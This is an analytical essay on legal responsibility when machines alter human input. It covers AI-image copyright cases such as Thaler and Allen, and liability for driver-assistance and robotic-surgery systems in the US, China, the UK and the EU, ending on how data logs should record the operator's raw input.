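Copyright law also sets a minimum contribution that a person must make to own a work, and effort matters little in meeting it. In 1991 the US Supreme Court held that labour alone does not earn copyright in a collection of facts. The law protects original expression, such as the particular words of a story or the arrangement of a picture. An artist who works for months through a machine may therefore own less than one who makes a quick sketch by hand.

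The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because it ties copyright to things only people have, such as a lifespan and heirs. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he made and used the machine, but the court did not consider this because he had not raised it in time. The ruling therefore excludes machines as authors but does not settle how much a human has to do to qualify as one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

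In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts alone do not currently give a user enough control over a picture to make her its author. A prompt conveys an idea, and the system determines how it is expressed. Revising the prompt many times doesn't change this, because the user is in effect rolling the dice again until she likes the result. Services that silently rewrite the prompt give her even less control over the picture.

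A person can still own what she contributes. If she feeds her own drawing into a generator and the drawing remains visible in the output, copyright covers that part. It can also cover her creative changes to generated material, or the way she selects and arranges it. In early 2025 the US Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture its maker assembled by repeatedly choosing regions and having software fill them in. The registration covers the selection and arrangement but not the generated pieces.

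Assistive edits don't affect copyright. The Copyright Office distinguishes tools that help a person express something, for example by removing an unwanted object from a scene or finding errors in code, from tools that make the expressive choices for her. A novelist whose word processor corrects her spelling owns the whole novel. This distinction is similar to the one between correction and substitution, but not identical. A generated picture that perfectly matches the user's wishes counts as carrying out what she was trying to do, but she can still own none of it because she did not determine its expression.

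*Allen v. Perlmutter* concerns whether a person can claim authorship of a picture generated from their prompts. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He says he entered at least 624 prompts before he was satisfied, and then edited the result with other software. In 2023 the Copyright Office refused to register the picture because he would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney had generated, though it was willing to consider his edits. He sued in federal court in Colorado in 2024, and in August 2025 asked the judge to rule in his favour without a trial.

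Allen's best argument is that he had a picture in mind and kept rejecting results until he got it. A photographer may likewise take hundreds of exposures of a scene she did not make. The Office answers that the photographer controls the framing, light and moment of each exposure, whereas Allen could not predict what the next prompt would produce. His many attempts show persistence, and perhaps taste, but also suggest that each prompt gave him little control. He may well deserve credit for choosing a striking picture, as the fair's judges evidently thought, without being the author of every detail in it.

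## Legal liability when a machine changed the input

Courts decided who was responsible for a machine's part in driving long before cars could steer themselves. The oldest rule, which they applied to cruise control, is that a driver who hands over part of the driving is still the driver. In *State v. Packin* (1969), a New Jersey appeals court heard the case of a man caught driving 69 miles per hour where the limit was 50. A garage had repaired his cruise control that morning, and he had set it to 50 and stopped watching the speedometer. The court held that he was still driving and needed only to touch the brake to slow down.

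*State v. Baker* (1977), from the Court of Appeals of Kansas, is a harder case because the driver had tried to regain control. Keith Baker was driving 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. He wanted to show that his cruise control had stuck in the "accelerate" position, and that pressing the off and coast buttons and tapping the brakes had not immediately worked. The trial judge refused to hear this evidence, convicted him and fined him $10 plus costs.

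Speeding was an absolute liability offence in Kansas, so the prosecution didn't have to prove a guilty state of mind. Baker accepted this but argued that even such an offence requires a voluntary act, and that his speeding had not been voluntary. The appeal judges agreed that an unforeseen event which a driver neither caused nor could prevent would be a valid defence. But Baker had chosen to drive and had switched on the cruise control himself, so in their view he "clearly was the agent in causing the act of speeding".

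### Brakes, throttles and cruise control

Other drivers had escaped conviction when their cars malfunctioned. In Minnesota, a man ran a flashing red light because his brakes failed without warning. In Connecticut, a spring in the throttle broke and the car sped up. The Kansas judges distinguished these cases, reasoning that brakes and throttles are essential to a car, whereas a driver who uses cruise control has voluntarily delegated part of his control to a device.

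The Ohio Supreme Court, however, reinstated the conviction of a bus driver who ran a stop sign when his brakes failed, even though someone else was responsible for maintaining them. In Colorado's *People v. Caddy*, the court likewise held that a misleading speedometer, which had read ten miles per hour too low, did not excuse speeding.

The distinction between essential parts and optional devices made sense in 1977, when drivers could leave cruise control off, but it suits newer corrections less well. The law requires emergency lane-keeping in new European cars, and if a driver switches it off, it comes back on the next time she starts the car. She has hardly delegated her steering to it as Baker delegated his speed. An electronic throttle is as essential as a throttle spring, but it also uses software to interpret how the driver presses the pedal.

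The New Jersey judges gave a better reason, which was that Packin had a chance to correct the fault and the Minnesota driver didn't. That standard would excuse a driver whose car swerves without warning, but not one whose car creeps above the limit for a mile. Baker falls between them. The Kansas judges noted that he stopped when the police told him to, but that doesn't show he could have slowed down earlier.

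These cases also reveal little about blame. The offence was minor, and the judges thought the evidence about the cruise control might well have counted in mitigation. A civil claim for a death or injury involves more money and a more complicated question about causes.

### When a machine breaks the chain

A person who sues for an injury must usually meet two tests of causation. Under the *but-for* test, she must show the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act. Under the test of *proximate cause*, the harm must also be of a kind the defendant could have foreseen. A later event "breaks the chain" of causation if it is so independent or unlikely that the court no longer holds the defendant liable for what followed.

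A person can be liable for an injury even when a machine's own movement came between their negligence and the harm. Bernstein's *Deviant Causation and the Law* discusses *Bunting v. Hogsett*, an old Pennsylvania railway case. A speeding engine was about to hit another train, so its engineer reversed the throttle, shut off the engine and jumped. The collision did not immediately injure Bunting, but it restarted the driverless engine, which then struck and injured him. The court still ruled for Bunting, because the engineer's negligence had caused the first collision, and that collision had opened the throttle.

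Courts are most willing to find a break in the chain of causation when another person has freely and deliberately intervened. A lane-keeping motor doesn't choose to intervene, so a careless driver cannot easily treat its response as the act of an independent third party. She has a better argument about foreseeability. When the daydreaming driver drifted towards a solid line, the obvious danger was that she would hit something beyond it, but her car swerved the other way and hit a motorcyclist. Her lawyer could argue that this was a different risk. The motorcyclist's lawyer could reply that an inattentive driver is dangerous whichever way the car goes.

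Either lawyer might win, since the outcome depends on how broadly the judge describes the risk. Bernstein argues that the law is too vague because it does not specify how far the actual course of events may differ from the expected one before responsibility changes. Machines that correct their operators' input will produce many such differences.

A driver's recklessness can also break the chain of causation in the maker's favour. Even if the car has a defect, the maker can argue that the driver alone caused the crash. Tesla made this argument in the most important American case so far.

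### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. McGee had set the cruise control to 45 miles per hour but was pressing the accelerator, which had raised the speed to 62, according to data from the car (CleanTechnica, 2025). He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it.

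The car went past a stop sign, crossed the junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him. McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs, and the case against Tesla went to a jury in Miami.

Pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control's braking. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) says that McGee was notified of this by a message on the screen, and that the car gave him four visual warnings and one audible one in the last 75 seconds. McGee testified that he had received no warning before the crash, according to CleanTechnica. On Tesla's account, this is almost the reverse of a silent correction, because the operator overrode the machine and was notified that he had. The plaintiffs complained that the car had not done more to correct him.

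The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective in three ways. Autopilot should not have worked on that kind of road, the car should have used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and its emergency braking should have responded to objects outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla answered that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It pointed out that McGee knew he was responsible for watching the road and admitted he would have braked if he had been looking.

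Judge Beth Bloom let the claims about design and warnings go to trial. She reasoned that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The plaintiffs had enough evidence that defects were a "substantial factor" in their injuries, as Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*.

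In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla had to pay only its share of the victims' losses. The jurors valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Tesla also owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

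The jurors reached the 67 and 33 percent by comparing fault, not by applying a formula. Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility leaves fault out. It would give McGee and Tesla each a degree of responsibility of 1 if the crash needed both his inattention and a defect in the car.

How much the percentages matter also depends on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that drivers are the victims in most fatal Autopilot crashes. In most states, a driver whom the jury found 67% responsible would collect nothing from the manufacturer, while a bystander hurt in the same crash could still collect 33% of their damages from it.

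### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* that the attorneys general of those three states asked the court on 9 July to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief for Tesla the same day, lists the appeal as pending.

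*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that ordinary consumers who were steering and accelerating, and so overriding the assistance, would not expect the car to take control back. This argument is persuasive for emergency braking. If a driver presses the accelerator and the car brakes, the machine has replaced the driver's command, and carmakers have good reasons to let the driver override the braking.

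The argument is less persuasive about the other two alleged defects. A car can refuse to engage Autopilot on an unsuitable road, or check whether the driver is looking, without overriding his foot on the accelerator. Tesla's better reply to those claims is on causation, where it says that the plaintiffs' experts only speculated that such features would have changed McGee's behaviour.

The parties also disagree about how to calculate the cap on punitive damages. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla says the calculation should start from the $42.6 million it owes after the reduction for McGee's fault. That would lower the $200 million to about $128 million even if Tesla lost every other argument.

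The appeal matters partly because few of these cases reach a verdict. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in September 2026 Tesla avoided a jury trial by settling a claim over a Model S that hit a fire engine in 2023 with Autopilot on. The terms are confidential. Such a settlement compensates the family but gives other courts no ruling to follow.

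### A pedal pressed to the floor in Texas

In another case, a driver overrode Tesla's self-driving software before a fatal crash. On 19 June 2026, his Model 3 went straight through a junction in Katy, Texas, where the road ended, and crashed into a house at more than 70 miles per hour, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. He told police that the software was on, Fortune (2026) reports. The override came to light within days. In July, the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirmed that he had engaged the software but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

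The driver's statement and the car's data are therefore compatible. A driver can have the system on and still command the speed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB released these findings, according to Covering Katy.

The data show the driver's raw input but not what the driver intended. Someone who means to brake but presses the accelerator by mistake leaves the same record as someone who wants to go faster, and the published findings do not establish which happened here. The difference could be crucial to a manslaughter charge in Texas, which requires recklessness. It might matter less in a civil claim, where pressing the wrong pedal can be negligent.

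### China divides the bill

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, published an opinion telling lower courts how to handle disputes about AI. It deals separately with cars that drive themselves and cars that only assist the driver. If a defect in an assisted car combines with the driver's fault to cause an injury, the victim can sue the driver and the maker or seller together. 安 explains in *读懂最高法新规* (2026) that the opinion relies on Article 1172 of the Civil Code. Each party pays in proportion to its responsibility, or an equal share if the court cannot determine the proportions.

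The court's research staff say that shared liability between the driver and the maker helps victims when the driver has no money and insurance doesn't cover the loss. The help is limited, because Article 1172 makes the maker liable only for its own share. The opinion has no such rule for fully self-driving cars. Zhang Li, a law dean in Beijing, suggests that this is because such a car has no driver, although he thinks the people inside could still have a duty to supervise it.

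The driver remains responsible for offences while an assistance system is on. A former prosecutor interviewed in 法治日报's *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* says fines and penalty points go to the driver even if the system ran the red light. No current rule allows these penalties to pass to the carmaker.

Guiding case 271, which the court published as a model for others, applies this to an extreme example. At 1:15 a.m. on 13 September 2025, a drunk man surnamed Wang drove out of his housing estate and switched on the assistance system. He had fitted an illegal accessory that fooled the system into registering an attentive driver. He then moved to the passenger seat and went to sleep. The car drove on for about twenty minutes and stopped in the road near his destination, where passers-by found it and called the police.

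Wang was not touching any controls for most of the journey, so there was no raw input. The court still convicted him of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan. It reasoned that the system could assist a driver but not replace him, and that a person who activates it still performs the driving task.

This is the rule from *Packin* and *Baker*, and the facts here support it better. Wang chose the destination, started the system and deliberately disabled the check that might have stopped the car. But saying that he was "performing the driving task" while asleep stretches the phrase. It would be more accurate to say that the law holds him to the driver's duties because he had no right to give them up. The difference matters for a sober driver who is watching the road when her car suddenly steers the wrong way. She may have the same duties as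 Wang, but she hasn't necessarily breached any of them.

### Above and below the line

United Kingdom law distinguishes driver assistance from self-driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. Once the government has authorised such a car, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives while the self-driving feature is on, and a company answers to the regulator instead. A 2018 Act requires the insurer to pay victims, and the insurer can then seek to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has planned to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027.

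A correction by a lane-keeping system falls below the threshold for immunity, so the driver has none, even during the half second when the motor is turning the wheel and no human could react. But she isn't automatically guilty of an offence. Careless driving means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and a swerve she could not prevent is poor evidence of that.

English law also accepts a sudden mechanical failure as a defence to dangerous driving. In *R v Spurge* (1961), the court limited the defence to faults the driver did not know about and could not have discovered with reasonable care. Spurge lost because he knew his car pulled to one side when he braked. A driver who has often felt her lane-keeping system tug the wrong way could lose for the same reason, while one who has never noticed it would have a much better defence. Silent correction may therefore help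 the operator in court, even though it makes the machine more dangerous to use.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does not distinguish between driver-assistance and self-driving systems. It applies to products that come on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The motorcyclist could therefore bring the same kind of claim over a lane-keeping system as over a car with no driver. The maker is also liable for defects it introduces later through updates.

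If a defect and a third person's carelessness together cause the harm, the maker still owes the victim the full amount and must try to recover part of it from the third person. The maker can reduce its payment only if the victim was at fault. The table applies each system's rule to Angulo's $70 million, assuming a court found a defect and assigned the driver 67% of the fault. Courts outside the United States would value the injury at far less, but the proportions would be the same.

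| | Who answers for the driving when the car only assists | What the maker could owe Angulo |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | The driver | $23.1 million, plus any punitive damages |
| China | The driver, who also gets the fines and points | $23.1 million, or $35 million if the court cannot determine the shares |
| United Kingdom | The driver | Up to $70 million, with a claim against the driver for his part |
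| European Union | The driver, under national law | Up to $70 million, with a claim against the driver under national law |

The differences matter most when the driver cannot pay. In Florida and under the Chinese rule, the victim then loses the driver's share of the damages unless insurance covers it. In Britain and the EU, the maker must pay it. European lawmakers chose this rule because they believe the seller of a defective product, rather than the injured bystander, should carry the risk of an insolvent driver, not because they think carmakers are more often at fault.

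The directive lets people claim compensation for destroyed or corrupted data only if they did not use the data for professional purposes. A private person could claim for a ruined family archive, but a geneticist whose research data Excel altered by turning gene names into dates, as in the report's first example, would need another legal ground.

### The surgeon, the hospital and the maker

Surgery adds another party, because a hospital usually owns the robot. The surgeon owes the patient the skill of a reasonably competent surgeon, which includes choosing patients suitable for robotic surgery and stopping if the robot malfunctions. The hospital must maintain the equipment and check that the surgeons it allows to operate are competent. The maker must supply a robot without defects and warn about its dangers.

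In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court settled whom the maker has to warn in that state. Fred Taylor had his prostate removed with a da Vinci robot in 2008. It was the surgeon's first unsupervised operation of this kind. Intuitive, the robot's maker, had advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to avoid obese patients, and Taylor was obese. The surgeon ran into complications and had to switch to open surgery. Taylor suffered serious lasting injuries and died four years later.

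The surgeon and the hospital settled, and a jury cleared Intuitive. Makers of medical products normally meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who then decides what is right for the patient, and Intuitive argued that it had done this. The Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and needed the information to decide which surgeons could use it and on what terms.

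This reasoning would apply well to silent corrections. If a filter can block a quick movement, the surgeon needs to know before she operates, and the hospital needs to know when it designs her training. But the dispute in *Taylor* was about whether the surgeon should have been using the robot on that patient. Nobody claimed that the robot had changed his movements.

Two women in Texas who had strokes after sinus operations have sued over the TruDi navigation system, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. They allege that the system, to which its maker had added AI, misled the surgeons about the position of the instruments. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the business, denies that the technology caused the injuries. If the women are right, the system affected the surgeons' decisions by giving them false information, but their hands still moved as they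 intended.

No published court decision appears to settle who is liable when a robot silently alters a surgeon's hand movement. The closest cases concern machines that visibly failed. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), a da Vinci robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation and the team could not get it working again, so the surgeon finished with other instruments. The patient lost his claim against Intuitive, the robot's manufacturer, because he had no expert to testify that the robot was defective or had caused his injuries.

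Tesla won in the same way in January 2026, when a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim that a frozen touchscreen had caused a crash, because the driver had offered no expert evidence of a malfunction, as Bloomberg Law reports in *Tesla Defeats Suit Alleging Frozen Touch Screen Caused Accident* (2026). Both claimants knew what they wanted to prove, but a patient under anaesthetic can't know that a filter changed a movement, and the surgeon may not know either. Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants misjudged which way their own hands had gone, so even a careful and honest surgeon could be a poor witness to her raw input.

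### What a log has to record

The lack of rulings is therefore partly a problem of evidence. Take the daydreaming driver's swerve again. Her hands and the lane-keeping motor both turn the same steering column, so the angle of the wheel shows only their combined effect. Suppose that at the start of the swerve the column received a net torque of 3 newton-metres to the left. At least three different events could have produced it:

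| Driver's torque | Motor's torque | Total | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 left | 0 | 3 left | The driver swerved |
| 0 | 3 left | 3 left | The car swerved and she did nothing |
| 2 right | 5 left | 3 left | The car swerved while she resisted |

The recorded wheel angle could be identical in three cases with very different legal positions. If only the driver turned the wheel, a claim against the maker would probably fail. If only the motor turned it, a court would ask whether the system was defective and whether the driver had time to respond. If the motor turned it while she was pushing the other way, she has strong evidence that the machine substituted its action for hers. Distinguishing these cases requires a log that records the driver's raw input separately from the motor's command.

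Standard crash recorders in American cars are not designed to separate the driver's input from the machine's. Federal rules specify data such as speed, braking and accelerator position over the last seconds before a crash. Where a recorder includes steering, the rules define it as the angle of the wheel. Accelerator position is a reasonably good record of what the driver did, since normally only the driver's foot moves the pedal, which is why investigators in Texas could identify the override so quickly. But when the driver and the machine move a control together, as they can with a steering wheel, its position doesn't show how much of the movement came from the driver.

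A da Vinci surgical robot has to measure the position of the surgeon's handles to move its instruments, and it measures the position of the instruments too. Researchers have recorded both to study surgical skill. An investigator with the same kind of recordings, along with the filter and motion-scaling settings, could compare the surgeon's movements with the robot's. However, it is difficult to get access to the data after an injury.

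### Who holds the log

A 2015 US law makes the data in a car's crash recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. But modern cars also send more detailed records to their makers, and these are usually the ones that show what an assistance system was doing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that within days of the crash in Katy, the head of Tesla's AI work published the accelerator's position on social media. The NTSB later confirmed what he had written. Even so, Tesla had a strong interest in the outcome, and it had the evidence before the public did and chose what to release first.

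In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding data from the crash, and a specialist they hired recovered records from the car's computer. Tesla says that the judge found no bad faith and that the plaintiffs' experts confirmed the relevant data had survived. The judge ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it suggested Tesla knew its system was defective. One of their experts told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded the punitive damages because of a cover-up, in which case the dispute over the data may have cost Tesla more than the crash itself.

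A missing log hurts different parties in different legal systems. In the United States, the claimant normally has to prove the defect, so she is likely to lose without records, although a judge can penalise a company for destroying evidence. Under China's Article 1172, if a court finds both a defect and driver fault but can't determine how much each contributed, it divides liability equally between the maker and the driver. A maker that was 80% responsible would then pay only 50%, and would have no reason to help the court find out. The Supreme People's Court has partly addressed this by allowing courts to demand true and complete event records from makers, sellers and operators.

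The EU's directive goes further and lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules remove most of the benefit of withholding a log, but a maker that stores only the executed action can hand over everything it has without revealing what the operator did.
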